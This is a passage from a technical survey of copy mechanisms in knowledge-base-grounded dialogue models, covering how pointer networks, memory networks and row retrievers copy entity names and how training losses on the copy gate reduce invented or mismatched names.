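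This is the same mixture in another form. The vocabulary's share of the total, 11.1 / 33.9 ≈ 0.33, serves as g, and the probabilities within each group are those of an ordinary softmax. The two designs differ in how they set g. In a shared softmax, a very high score for one remembered name also raises the total weight on generating. An explicit gate can keep that weight low even when the generator scores a name very highly. See and colleagues consider it an advantage that the gate raises or lowers the probability of all copied words at once. Gu and colleagues preferred the shared softmax as a more flexible way to combine generating and copying. Neither paper compares the two designs with everything else held equal.

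Eric and Manning's output layer has |V| + m options, one for each of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary and one for each of the m tokens in the dialogue so far. In their formula, this layer takes the attention weights as input, along with s_t and c_t.

CopyNet and the pointer-generator can copy any word in the input, including "the". Eric and Manning instead trained their model to copy only KB entities mentioned in the dialogue and to take all other words from the vocabulary. In their best model, each entity in the input is also labeled with its type, one of eight in the KB. The label helps the decoder find, for example, a cuisine even if it has never seen that one.

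Eric and Manning describe their model's input as the utterances of the user and the system so far. If the input contains nothing else, the decoder can copy the cuisine or area that a user asked for, or the name of a restaurant already mentioned, but it has to generate the name of a restaurant that it recommends for the first time.

### Results with and without copying

The table shows their results on the DSTC2 test set. The last column gives entity F1 on the development set, a separate part of the data used to tune the models.

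| Model | Entity F1 | Replies matched exactly (%) | BLEU | Entity F1, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one layer | 69.7 | 46.4 | 55.0 | 68.7 |
| With attention | 67.1 | 46.0 | 56.6 | 66.1 |
| With attention and copying | 71.6 | 47.3 | 55.4 | 72.5 |
| With entity types as well | 72.9 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 72.3 |

Adding the copy mechanism to the model with attention raised entity F1 by 4.5 points. This is the direct comparison because the two models differ only in copying. The plain model, which has neither attention nor copying and generates every name from its vocabulary, was harder to beat, with an entity F1 of 69.7. The copying model scored 1.9 points higher than the plain model on the test set and 3.8 higher on the development set. Adding entity types raised the score by 1.3 points on the test set but lowered it by 0.2 on the development set, so their effect is uncertain.

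The plain model probably does well because the same Cambridge restaurants presumably appear in DSTC2's training and test dialogues, so a remembered name is often the right one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about performance with a KB that changes, and the gain in F1 does not necessarily mean fewer invented names.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues tests new names more directly. They collected 173 patterns from a Chinese discussion forum, such as greeting a user by the name they have just given, and filled them with names, dates and similar phrases. In one version of the data, the training and test phrases came from the same pool, and in the other they did not overlap. The table gives the percentage of replies that matched the reference exactly.

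| Model | Same pool of phrases | New phrases in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 44.1 | 13.5 |
| CopyNet | 61.2 | 50.5 |

When the phrases were new, accuracy fell by more than two thirds without copying and by about a sixth with it. This is good evidence that copying helps with unseen names, but the task is easier than recommending a restaurant because the phrase to copy is in the user's message and the model does not have to choose among records.

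Putting the KB in the model's input can cancel the benefit of copying. When Raghu and colleagues trained a copying model this way on CamRest, its entity F1 was 32.2, against 40.6 for a similar model without copying. They attribute the poor result to the long input and the small training set. A decoder that can copy any name in the KB still has to learn which one to copy.

### What copying guarantees

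P_c gives zero probability to any token that is not in the input. If each name is one token and g is exactly 0, the system therefore cannot introduce an invented name, though this guarantee covers less than it may seem to.

A decoder copies tokens from its input, which includes the dialogue history and therefore the system's own earlier replies. If the system invented the name "Siam Garden" two turns ago, the decoder can now copy it from that history.

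Copying also does not ensure that the name comes from the right record. Suppose the copy distribution gives 0.80 to Copper_Pot and 0.10 to Blue_Lantern, and the generator is as before, with no probability for Copper_Pot. At g = 0.9 the system writes the invented Siam_Garden, and at g = 0.1 it writes Copper_Pot, which exists but is in the south. Lowering the gate replaces an invented entity with a wrong one. All three models that gave the wrong address in Raghu and colleagues' Bangkok dialogue were able to copy.

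*Multi-level Memory for Task Oriented Dialogs* (2018) tested a copying model on in-car dialogues whose reference replies contained 930 entities that it should have copied from the KB. Only 37.5% of them appeared in the model's replies. The other 62.5% are not necessarily all errors, but many could be wrong names or omissions.

The formula does not keep the gate low either. In the news summariser of See and colleagues, the average gate rose from about 0.30 early in training to 0.53 at the end, but was only 0.17 at test time. They attribute the gap to the decoder seeing the correct previous words in training but only its own at test time. The gate also varied within sentences and was highest at points of uncertainty, such as the beginnings of sentences and the joins between copied fragments. A reply like "Blue Lantern is at 12 Mill Road" begins with the name, so a gate that behaved in the same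 way would be high at the name, where it should be low. It is unclear whether dialogue models share this pattern. In one bAbI example, Raghu and colleagues measured a gate of about 0.00003 at a restaurant name, but they had trained their model with an extra loss that favours copying.

Even text that is almost entirely copied can be false. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, tested the pointer-generator on the same kind of news and found that about 65% of the gate values lay between 0.1 and 0.2. The model copied 30% of its sentences word for word. Three people checked 100 summaries against the articles, and at least two of them found factual errors in eight. See and colleagues had reported that their model almost always copied factual details correctly. Both findings can hold, because a summary can connect correct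 details in the wrong way. In one summary, the attention jumped from one clause to another, and the model wrote that the video game Space Invaders "was developed in japan 's corridors of power". A dialogue system could make the same kind of error by giving Copper Pot's address as Blue Lantern's.

### How copying can create a name that does not exist

When a name consists of several tokens, the decoder chooses each one separately. The formula does not require the second token to come from the position after the first, so the decoder can produce a nonexistent name even when it copies every token.

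Suppose that "Blue" and "Lantern" are separate tokens, and that the KB also lists Orchid House, River House and Temple House. The decoder has correctly copied "Blue" and now needs the next token. It puts a weight of 0.40 on "Lantern" and 0.15 on each of the three occurrences of "House". P_c adds up the weights of equal tokens, which helps when each token is a complete name, but here it combines weights from three unrelated restaurants. "House" gets 0.45, so the decoder copies it instead of "Lantern". The reply then contains "Blue House", a restaurant that does not exist. This can happen even if the gate is 0 throughout.

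A change of gate within the name can cause the same kind of error. Suppose the decoder copies "Blue" and the gate then rises to 0.6. A Thai restaurant called Siam Garden appeared often in the training data, so the generator assigns 0.70 to "Garden" and 0 to "Lantern", while the copy distribution assigns 0.80 to "Lantern". The mixture is 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42 for "Garden" and 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 for "Lantern", so the reply says "Blue Garden". To prevent this, the gate has to be low enough at every token of the name. Even if each token had an independent 95% chance of being right, a five-token name would be entirely correct only 77% of the time.

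The published examples mostly show names that lost a part. In *Sequential Copying Networks* (2018), Zhou, Yang and colleagues show a headline from a model that copies word by word, in which "guyana's president cheddi jagan" became "guyana 's president jagan". They point out that deciding on each word separately can also put an unrelated word in the middle of a phrase. *CopyMTL* (2019) describes a related fault in CopyRE, a system that extracts facts from text by copying one token per entity. For a fact about a birthplace, CopyRE copied "Jobs" for the person and "Francisco" for the city. A reader may still understand a shortened name, but a program that looks it up in a KB will probably find nothing.

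CopyNet includes a partial remedy, which Gu and colleagues call selective read. After the decoder copies a token, it receives the encoder's vector for that token's position in the input. This vector reflects the position as well as the word, so the decoder can learn to copy the token that follows. They tested CopyNet on strings of random symbols, where a prediction counted only if the whole output was correct. When the task was to reproduce one string of up to 15 symbols inside a fixed pattern, CopyNet succeeded in 93.7% of cases and a model with attention alone in 69.4%. With two such strings, the figures were 77.5% and 2.6%. Selective read thus makes a copied sequence more likely to stay together but does not guarantee it.

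Zhou and colleagues instead let the decoder copy a whole span in one action. It chooses a start position and then an end position, and the probability of the span is

p(span) = (1 − g) × p(start) × p(end)

If the copied span starts at "Blue" and ends at the "Lantern" next to it, it cannot include a token from another restaurant. On news headlines with their original names and numbers, the model that copies spans scored 47.13 on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, compared with 46.52 for word-by-word copying. The gain is small, but ROUGE-1 hardly reflects whether names are copied whole, since a headline that drops one word of a name loses only one matching word.

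A decoder that copies spans is prone to getting their boundaries wrong. One headline from the same model ends with the copied span "product exporting countries annually", which is one word too long. *CopyNext* (2020), which uses span copying to label names in text, also lists wrong boundaries among its main types of error. In a KB written out as one long sequence, a span that ends too late could run from one restaurant's name into the next record. A system could prevent this by accepting only spans that match a complete KB value, or by storing each value as a single unit, as the older dialogue datasets do.

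## How the stored records decide which name is copied

If each KB value is a single token, a decoder that always copies cannot assemble a name like "Blue House", but it can still copy the wrong value. The KB of three fictional restaurants holds twelve values, and only 12 Mill Road is correct when a user asks for the address of the Thai restaurant in the north. To copy it, the decoder's attention has to select the right record, Blue Lantern, and then the right field, the address.

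The user will notice if the system copies a value from the wrong field, as in "Blue Lantern is at Thai". A value from the wrong record is harder to notice, because "Blue Lantern is at 7 Bridge Lane" makes sense even though the address is Copper Pot's.

How hard it is to find the right record depends partly on how the model stores the KB. The short facts into which many dialogue models split a record are triples of subject, relation and object. Blue Lantern's record becomes:

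(Blue_Lantern, area, north)

(Blue_Lantern, food, Thai)

(Blue_Lantern, address, 12_Mill_Road)

In the original table, "Thai" and "12 Mill Road" are in the same row, but in the triples only the restaurant's name connects them. *Multi-level Memory for Task Oriented Dialogs* illustrates the problem with travel packages from Dallas to Mannheim. One triple gives the Regal Resort's five-star category and another gives its $2800 price. If a user asks what the five-star hotel costs, the model has to link the two triples through the hotel's name.

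### Mem2Seq: a flat memory

*Mem2Seq* (Madotto, Wu and Fung, 2018) puts the dialogue and the KB into one list of memory cells. Each word of the dialogue has its own cell, tagged with the speaker and the time step. Each KB triple also has one cell, whose vector is the sum of its subject, relation and object vectors. When the decoder points to a triple, it copies only the object.

The decoder reads this list several times for each token it writes, and each reading is a "hop". At each hop it compares a query vector q with the vector m_i of every cell, and adds what it finds to the query:

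p_i = exp(q · m_i) / Σ_j exp(q · m_j)

o = Σ_i p_i m'_i

new q = q + o

Here m'_i is the vector that cell i will have at the next hop. The last hop's weights p_i serve as the copy distribution. In Mem2Seq, g is in effect always 0 or 1. The model's list ends with an extra cell, the sentinel, and the decoder generates a word from P_g when it points to that cell.

Repeated reading lets the model combine triples. Suppose the first hop gives a weight of 0.25 to each of the four triples that contain "Thai" or "north". Two of them belong to Blue Lantern, one to Casa Verde and one to Copper Pot. The sum o contains the vector for Blue_Lantern with a weight of 0.50 and those for the other two names with 0.25 each. At the next hop, the query reflects both the user's request for an address and the higher weight on Blue Lantern, so Blue Lantern's address should get the highest score. The margin may be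 small, though. If the three address triples score 2, 1 and 1, their weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Madotto, Wu and Fung observed that the last hop usually concentrates on one token, and that the model makes mistakes when it does not.

Extra hops helped on some tasks. In bAbI task 3, where the system recommends restaurants in order of rating, the share of exactly matched replies rose from 87.0% with one hop to 94.5% with three and 94.7% with six. On the in-car dataset SMD, the entity score rose from 32.4 with one hop to 33.4 with three, then fell to 23.6 with six. Madotto, Wu and Fung call this score F1, but according to *Multi-level Memory for Task Oriented Dialogs* it is recall.

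With a flat memory of triples, the decoder copies only objects, so it cannot copy a restaurant's name from a triple in which the name is the subject. Raghu and colleagues found that the Mem2Seq experiments had avoided this problem by reversing the rating triples in the bAbI data, which made the name the object. When they trained Mem2Seq on the original triples, its accuracy on task 3 fell from 94.7% to 74.9%, and the share of dialogues without a mistake fell from 62.1% to 0.

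The dialogue half of the memory has a different weakness. Each word is stored in its own cell, with no information about its neighbours. In one bAbI test with only unseen entities, a user asks for a table for five with Korean cuisine in Beijing, and later for an overpriced restaurant. The correct database call contains "korean beijing five overpriced", but Mem2Seq produced "overpriced korean korean overpriced". If "korean" never appeared in training, the word "cuisine" beside it is the best clue to its meaning, and the flat memory largely discards that clue.

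### BoSsNet: short sequences and two-level attention

BoSsNet, the model of Raghu and colleagues, also uses triples but keeps the order of the words. It stores each utterance and each triple as a short sequence in one memory cell. A bidirectional recurrent network encodes the sequence, producing a vector ψ_i for cell i as a whole and a vector φ_ij for each token j in it. The token vector depends on the surrounding words as well as the token itself, even when the token is an unseen cuisine.

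To copy a token, the decoder first spreads its attention over the cells and then over the tokens inside each cell. With s_t as the decoder's state, the calculation is:

α_i = exp(s_t · ψ_i) / Σ_k exp(s_t · ψ_k)

e_ij = s_t · φ_ij

β_ij = α_i × exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

P_c(w) = Σ β_ij, over all i and j where w_ij = w

α_i is the weight of a cell, and β_ij is the final weight of one token. Unlike Mem2Seq, BoSsNet can copy any part of a triple, including the subject.

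Suppose the decoder is about to name a Thai restaurant in the north. It gives α = 0.35 to (Blue_Lantern, food, Thai), 0.30 to (Blue_Lantern, area, north), 0.20 to (Copper_Pot, food, Thai) and 0.15 to (Casa_Verde, area, north). Inside each cell, 0.90 of the attention goes to the name. The copy probability of Blue_Lantern is (0.35 + 0.30) × 0.90 = 0.585, compared with 0.18 for Copper_Pot and 0.135 for Casa_Verde. Each triple satisfies only one of the user's conditions, so the right name is clearly ahead because the probabilities from both of Blue_Lantern's cells are added together.

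A few tokens later, the decoder needs the address. Its attention moves to the address triples and, inside them, from the subject to the object:

| Cell | Weight of the cell | Weight of the object inside it | Copy probability of the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Blue_Lantern, address, 12_Mill_Road) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.540 |
| (Copper_Pot, address, 7_Bridge_Lane) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| (Casa_Verde, address, 40_Station_Street) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

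The first level selects the record and the second selects a field within it, so the second level can't correct an error made at the first. If the cell weights were 0.35 for Blue Lantern and 0.50 for Copper Pot, their addresses would get 0.315 and 0.45, and the decoder would copy Copper Pot's address, producing "Blue Lantern is at 7 Bridge Lane". The decoder computes new cell weights for every token. The name it has just written can guide those weights, but nothing in the formulas requires the address to come from the same restaurant.

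Raghu and colleagues plotted the attention weights for one bAbI dialogue in which the user had rejected the highest-rated restaurant. The two-level attention favoured the next-best restaurant and suppressed the rejected one. Without the sequences in memory, entity F1 on CamRest fell from 43.1 to 29.

### Keeping each record whole

With triples, the model has to reconstruct a link that the original table already contained. *Multi-level Memory for Task Oriented Dialogs* avoids this by storing each search result as a unit, whose vector is the sum of its values' vectors. The vector for Blue Lantern's record combines "Thai" and "north", so it can match both conditions in one step, even if the name is new. The decoder attends to the search queries made so far, then to the results of each query, and finally to the fields of each result. A value's copy probability is the product of these three attention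 weights.

The paper also tests how much the storage contributes by comparing Mem2Seq with a version that separates the dialogue from the KB triples, and then replacing the triples with whole records. The scores are entity F1. Frames is a dataset of conversations about travel packages.

| Storage | In-car, all | In-car, navigation | CamRest | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and triples together (Mem2Seq) | 40.9 | 21.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
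| Dialogue and triples apart | 44.2 | 24.0 | 55.0 | 36.5 |
| Dialogue and whole records apart | 55.1 | 44.5 | 61.4 | 39.7 |

Using whole records raised F1 in every column, including by 20.5 points in navigation. This is the most direct evidence here that the form of the KB affects which entities a model copies.

The model still has to choose among the records. In an analysis of errors from 100 Frames dialogues, 27% of the errors occurred because the attention picked the wrong knowledge base result. In one sample dialogue about the guest rating of a 3.5-star hotel in Pittsburgh, this model gives the right figure, 8.86, while an earlier model based on triples gives 8.22, the rating of a different hotel.

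### The KB retriever: one row, then one column

Qin and colleagues go a step further and make the model commit to one row. Their retriever adds up the word vectors of the dialogue to form a query, and adds up the cell vectors of each row to represent that row. A memory network with three hops then gives each row a probability. The retriever keeps the most probable row and sets a marker t to 1 for its cells and 0 for all others. While writing the reply, the decoder gives each column a score c, which depends on the column's name and the decoder's state. The retrieval score of a cell is the product of the two:

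v = t × c

Suppose Blue Lantern matches both of the user's conditions and gets a row score of 4, while Casa Verde and Copper Pot each match one and get 2. The softmax turns these scores into about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the retriever keeps Blue Lantern. When the decoder needs an address, it might score the name column 1, area 0, food 0 and address 4. Blue Lantern's address, 12 Mill Road, then gets a retrieval score of 4, while 7 Bridge Lane gets 0 because the retriever did not keep its row.

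The published formula adds v to the decoder's ordinary scores before a shared softmax over the vocabulary and the KB values, so a KB value that scores 0 in v can still be chosen. If the KB cells were the only options and had no scores besides v, 12 Mill Road would get a probability of 0.81, and the eight values of the other two restaurants would together get 0.12. The retriever therefore makes mixing records much less likely but does not rule it out.

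The datasets do not label which row a reply depends on, so Qin and colleagues infer it. They count how many of each row's values occur in the whole dialogue and use the row with the most matches as the label. In the dialogue about the Valero petrol station, Valero's row has four matches and the row for a tea shop called Teavana has one, "road block nearby". One version of the retriever learns from these labels alone (distant supervision). The other learns from them first and then trains together with the decoder, using Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation of choosing a single row that lets training adjust the choice.

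A single row can support 80% of replies in the weather domain, 90% in CamRest and 95% in navigation. Most of the weather exceptions don't need a second row either. For example, one reply is "It's not rainy today" where the KB value is "sunny". But some replies need several rows. An SMD reply printed by Raghu and colleagues offers the driver two tea shops, Teavana and Cafe Venetia, with the distance to each, so a model that can use only one row cannot reliably produce it.

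### How often a reply stays within one row

Qin and colleagues measure consistency on replies that contain several entities. They count such a reply as consistent only if all its entities belong to the row that the matching procedure labelled. "Blue Lantern is at 7 Bridge Lane" fails because it mixes two rows. "Copper Pot is at 7 Bridge Lane" uses one row, but it fails if the labelled row is Blue Lantern's. "It is at 7 Bridge Lane" is not counted because it has only one entity. Since each dialogue has just one label, a correct reply can also fail when the user moves on to a second place.

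The results are for navigation. People rated correctness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Consistent replies (%) | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Net | 21.2 | 4.14 |
| Mem2Seq | 38.1 | 4.29 |
| DSR | 70.3 | 4.59 |
| KB retriever, distant supervision | 65.8 | 4.53 |
| KB retriever, Gumbel-Softmax | 72.1 | 4.64 |

The model with the better retriever gave consistent replies almost twice as often as Mem2Seq, but more than a quarter of its replies were still inconsistent. The table does not isolate the retriever's effect because it does not include the same network without the retriever.

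DSR (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Task-oriented Dialogue with Dialogue State Representation*) comes close without selecting a single row. It computes a probability for each row from the dialogue history. The decoder then gives each column a probability, and the probability of copying a cell is the product of the two. If Blue Lantern's row has probability 0.79 and the address column 0.85, 12 Mill Road gets 0.67. The row probabilities depend only on the history, so they stay the same throughout the reply. If no value occurs in two rows, the most probable name and the most probable address always come from the same record. Mem2Seq and BoSsNet recompute their weights at every token and lack this property. Keeping the row probabilities fixed may therefore matter more than discarding all rows but one.

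DSR also needs a training reward to learn to find the right row. The reward favors rows whose values appear in the dialogue so far or in the reference reply. Without it, DSR's entity F1 in navigation dropped from 56.9 to 46.0.

Consistency also fell as the KB grew from one row to five when Qin and colleagues tested the retriever trained with distant supervision. With one row, the retriever cannot pick the wrong record, and each further row adds another wrong record it could pick. Five rows is a very small KB, since even CamRest covers 99 restaurants.

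Huang, Quan and Wang later used a stricter consistency measure in *Autoregressive Entity Generation for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog*. All entities in the user's message and the reply must fit one KB record, and the score is an average over all turns. On single-domain MultiWOZ dialogues, GPT-2 trained on dialogues made from the KB scored 54.46. Their own model, which writes out a complete KB record before the reply, scored 56.84. In one example, the GPT-2 model gives the right address and postcode for a restaurant called Graffiti, but the phone number that the CamRest KB lists for Pizza Hut Fen Ditton. The two consistency measures use different rules and datasets, so their percentages are not comparable.

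### Unseen names that the model cannot tell apart

Suppose a fourth restaurant, Red Kettle, opens at 9 Mill Road. Like Blue Lantern, it serves Thai food in the north, and neither name occurred in training. The system recommends Blue Lantern and the user asks for its address. A person would look for the same name in the KB. A network compares vectors, and a network with a fixed list of known tokens commonly gives all unknown tokens the same vector. Both address triples then look like this to the attention:

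(unknown, address, unknown)

If two cells have the same vector, their product with the decoder's state is the same, whatever that state is. They therefore get equal weights, and the right address has at most an even chance against the wrong one. With n such restaurants, the chance is 1/n. The sum in P_c compares the actual tokens, but only after the attention weights are set, so it cannot correct them.

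This explains the wrong address in Raghu and colleagues' Bangkok dialogue, where none of the four Thai restaurants in the knowledge base had appeared in training. Raghu and colleagues conclude that the models have to pick an address at random, and are less likely to succeed as more of the restaurants are unseen.

Whole records help with this problem only if the restaurants differ in a familiar value that the user has mentioned, such as the price range. If both rows contain "Thai", "north" and an unknown name, the row vectors give the retriever no useful way to choose between them. It may then pick the wrong restaurant for the whole reply, which would be consistent but incorrect. The model needs some way to recognise that the name in the dialogue matches the name in the KB, such as the exact string comparison that a pipeline makes whenever it searches by name.

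### Finding a record in a language model's input

Language models split names into word pieces, so "Blue Lantern" and "Red Kettle" have different representations even if both names are new. Models can also link a name to its attributes without already knowing the name. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) argues that a model assigns the same abstract label, a "binding ID", to an entity and its attribute, and later uses that label to find the attribute.

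Finding the right record can still be difficult in a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with inputs like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and questions like "Who loves pie?" They replaced parts of a model's internal state with those from a different input to see how the answer changed. When the list had 20 groups of linked words, a group's position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and its signal spread to neighbouring groups. The models made up for this with two sharper signals, one based on the word in the question and one that points directly to the answer. If those signals fail, a model might give the address of the next restaurant in the list.

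Recent tests on tables count row and column errors separately, which the dialogue studies mostly did not do. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026) asks models for one cell, such as the salary of the employee named Bob. When a table of 4 rows and 64 columns was written row by row under a single header, Qwen Coder answered from the correct row in 69.0% of cases but from the correct column in only 4.0%, and its exact accuracy was 2.7%. When a table of 64 rows and 4 columns was written column by column, it answered from the correct column in 77.0% of cases but from the correct row in only 7.0%, and its exact accuracy was 6.7%. *MMTU* (2025) found a similar asymmetry when models had to retrieve one planted fact. Accuracy was 0.81 with 50 rows and 5 columns, but 0.43 with 5 rows and 50 columns.

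*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In its tests, a language model found and copied a particular column among up to 60 others with almost no errors. This was probably easier than copying names in dialogue, because the input included solved examples and the same column held the answer in every row, whereas a dialogue system has to find a different cell for each question.

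Restaurant records usually have few fields, perhaps ten. A prompt can repeat the field name beside every value, so the model does not have to count columns. The number of records is harder to control, but a search that returns only the few that match the user's request leaves the model fewer wrong names to copy.

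## Training losses that discourage generating KB tokens

A decoder that points at the right record will still generate a name memorized from training if its gate gives enough weight to generation. The model learns the gate's values during training, and the usual loss does not reward copying a name over generating it.

### Why likelihood training can favour generating

Training normally minimises −log p for each token of the reference reply, where p = g · P_g + (1 − g) · P_c is the probability that the decoder gives to that token. The loss changes with the gate at the rate

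∂(−log p)/∂g = (P_c − P_g) / p

To reduce the loss, training lowers g when copying gives the reference token more probability than generating does, and raises g in the opposite case.

Suppose the reference token is Siam_Garden, a restaurant that was open and in the KB when the training conversations took place. The decoder can produce the token by generating it or copying it. After some training, the generator gives it a probability of 0.9, while the attention, which has to find the right record, gives it only 0.3. At g = 0.5, p is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.3 − 0.9) / 0.6 = −1, so training raises g. If P_g and P_c stayed the same, g would keep rising until it reached 1. The model's output would then be correct for the training KB, but it would still recommend Siam Garden after the restaurant had closed.

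An early lead for the generator also tends to grow. The two distributions learn from a token in proportion to what they contribute to p, and the generator's share is

r = g · P_g / p

In the example, r is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75, so the attention receives a quarter of the learning signal. The generator's share can be much larger earlier in training. If the generator gives the name a probability of 0.5 and an untrained attention gives it 0.01, the generator's share at g = 0.5 is 0.98. Learning to answer requests for Thai food in the north with Siam_Garden is easier than learning to match a request with a record, so the generator will often give the correct name a higher probability than the attention does.

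Ordinary training can still teach copying when the KB differs between training dialogues, because the same request then leads to different names and the generator can't rely on memorizing them. Suppose the generator can give the right name a probability of at most 0.5, while attention gives it 0.8. With the generation gate at 0.5, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate is 0.3 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46, so training lowers the gate and favors copying. This is presumably why the pointer-generator of See and colleagues could learn to copy from news articles without labels, since each article has its own names. The risk of learning to generate names instead is greatest when all the training dialogues share one KB, as in bAbI and CamRest.

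### The disentangle loss

Raghu, Gupta and Mausam (2018), in *Hierarchical-Pointer Generator Memory Network for Task Oriented Dialog*, an early version of the BoSsNet paper, added a second loss that acts directly on the gate. The later version calls it the disentangle loss. Each token of the reference reply gets a label D, which is 1 if the token occurs in the KB and 0 if it does not. The aim is to copy the tokens with D = 1 and generate the others, which requires

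L_d = −Σ_t [D_t · log(1 − g_t) + (1 − D_t) · log g_t]

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t) + γ · L_d

The weight γ sets the strength of the second loss relative to the first. For a KB token, the added gradient is γ / (1 − g), which is 2γ at g = 0.5. In the Siam Garden example, the likelihood contributes −1, so the total is 2γ − 1, and the gate falls when γ is greater than 0.5. The settings published with the *BossNet* code use γ = 1.5 for bAbI task 3 and 1.0 for everything else.

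The formula above follows the stated aim rather than the later preprint's formula, which swaps the label and the gate. As printed, that formula rewards the model for generating KB tokens. The intended direction is clear from the early version, which sets the gate's target to 0 at a KB word and 1 at any other word to enforce copying. The code's instructions describe the weight as applying to "copy", which agrees with this but does not give the formula. The abstract of the published paper by Raghu and colleagues states only the general aim of learning language and knowledge separately.

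A γ above 0.5 does not close the gate completely in the example. With P_g and P_c held fixed, and P_g the larger, the total loss is lowest at

g* = (P_g / (1 + γ) − P_c) / (P_g − P_c)

or at 0 if this is negative. For P_g = 0.9 and P_c = 0.3, the gate settles at 0.25 with γ = 1 and at 0.10 with γ = 1.5. It reaches 0 only if P_g is no more than 1 + γ times P_c. With an attention that gives the right name just 0.01, γ = 1 leaves the gate at about 0.49. The loss is therefore weakest where the model is worst at finding the record. It also does nothing directly to improve the attention, since D records that a token is in the KB and not which record it should come from.

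The generator also retains memorized names. At g = 0.25 in the example, half of p still comes from generating, so the generator continues to learn "Siam_Garden" as the answer to this request. The disentangle loss only lowers the weight on the memorized name, so the model can generate it again if the gate is higher in a new context.

The early version also multiplied the copy distribution by a setting, ρ. Raghu and colleagues introduced it after the loss on the gate had helped less than they expected. They reasoned that the model first learns to generate almost everything because ordinary words outnumber KB words in the replies. Values of ρ above 1 counteract this. With ρ = 4, the copy probability of 0.3 counts as 1.2 against the generator's 0.9, so the likelihood itself favours copying. This calculation leaves out a softmax that the early version applies to the mixture. The later settings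 no longer include ρ.

### Hiding KB words during training

A low gate helps little if the model cannot identify which token to copy. BoSsNet can identify an unseen cuisine or restaurant from the words around it, but ordinary training does not encourage it to learn this, because every name is familiar.

Raghu and colleagues therefore hide random KB words during training. The early version calls this KB dropout and applies it to the dialogue history. The later version calls it disentangle label dropout, which is slightly misleading because the method drops random words whose label is 1, not the labels themselves. In *BossNet*, the word-drop probability is 0.1 for SMD and 0.2 for the other datasets.

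One of their test dialogues shows why this should help. A user asks for a table in Tokyo "for two with thai cuisine", and the system has to put the cuisine into a database call. Even if "thai" never occurred in training, a model trained on many requests like "with [hidden word] cuisine", where it had to copy the hidden word, can use "with" and "cuisine" to find the position to copy from.

Such context can show that a token is a cuisine or a restaurant's name, but it cannot distinguish two unseen restaurants whose records are otherwise alike.

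### Supervised switches and other penalties

The disentangle loss was not the first attempt to tell a model when to copy. Gulcehre and colleagues treated the choice as part of the training data. For a word labelled as copied, their loss is

−log(1 − g) − log P(position)

and for every other word it is

−log g − log P_g(w)

The loss never adds the copy and generation probabilities for a token together. If Siam_Garden has the label "copy", the generator's probability for it does not enter the loss, so that probability cannot raise the gate value, and the generator does not learn the name from that token.

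How much of this benefit a dialogue system would get depends on which words are labelled for copying. In one version of their news data, Gulcehre and colleagues created pointers only for words that occurred fewer than five times, which produced 2.7 pointers per 100 training examples. Under that rule, a restaurant name that appears often in the training dialogues would have no pointer, even though frequent names are the ones a generator memorises. Their second version created pointers for named entities, which is closer to what a changing KB requires.

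*Few-Shot NLG with Pre-Trained Language Model* (Chen, Eavani and colleagues, 2019) returns to supervision for a different reason. Its system writes a sentence about a person, book or song from a table of facts, after training on 50 to 500 examples. The generator, GPT-2, can already spell most of the values in the table, so missing vocabulary doesn't force it to copy, and a few hundred examples may be too few for it to learn when copying works better. Chen and colleagues match each reference sentence against the table and add a penalty of λ · g at the matching tokens, with λ = 0.7.

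The gradient of this penalty is 0.7 for any gate value. In the Siam Garden example, the total gradient at g = 0.5 is −1 + 0.7 = −0.3, so training still favours generating. Training would favour copying if the generator gave the name a lower probability. With P_g = 0.4 and P_c = 0.3, the likelihood contributes only about −0.29, and the total is positive. The penalty therefore works better against a moderate preference for generating than against a firmly memorised name.

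Chen and colleagues also give the gate the table field that matches the decoder's current input and the position within that field. This could help with names that span several tokens. After "persipura", the first word of a football club's name, these inputs can indicate that the decoder is partway through the name and that the next token should also come from the table.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Retrieve Entity-Aware Knowledge and Generate Responses with Copy Mechanism*, use a penalty that needs no labels. Their system answers questions that the usual database does not cover, such as whether a hotel allows pets, from short question-and-answer texts. It first selects one text and then writes a reply in two parts, an answer and a closing phrase like "Can I help you with anything else?" Only the answer uses the copy mechanism. The added loss is the sum of the squared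 gate over every token of that part:

L_norm = Σ_t g_t²

Its gradient is 2g. At g = 0.5, with the weight of 1 that Tan and colleagues used, this cancels the −1 from the likelihood.

Because the sum covers every token, it also penalises generating words that the system cannot copy. In one of their examples, the source text says that booking confirmations "will be sent via text messages shortly", and the reference answer is "You will be sent a confirmation text very shortly." Counting whole words, five of the nine are in the source text. The model has to generate the other four ("You", "a", "confirmation" and "very"), and the penalty pulls the gate down at each one. The best compromise at such a word is g = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the word's probability can be at most 0.71.

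The table compares the losses at two kinds of token. One is a memorised name in the KB or source text, with P_g = 0.9 and P_c = 0.3. The other is an ordinary word absent from the input, so P_c = 0. The last two columns give the gate value that minimises the loss when P_g and P_c are fixed.

| Training loss | Added gradient at the name, g = 0.5 | Gate at the name | Gate at the ordinary word |
|---|---|---|---|
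| Likelihood only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues, λ = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Tan and colleagues, weight 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Disentangle loss, γ = 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Disentangle loss, γ = 1.5 | 3 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Gulcehre and colleagues | replaces the likelihood | 0 | 1 |

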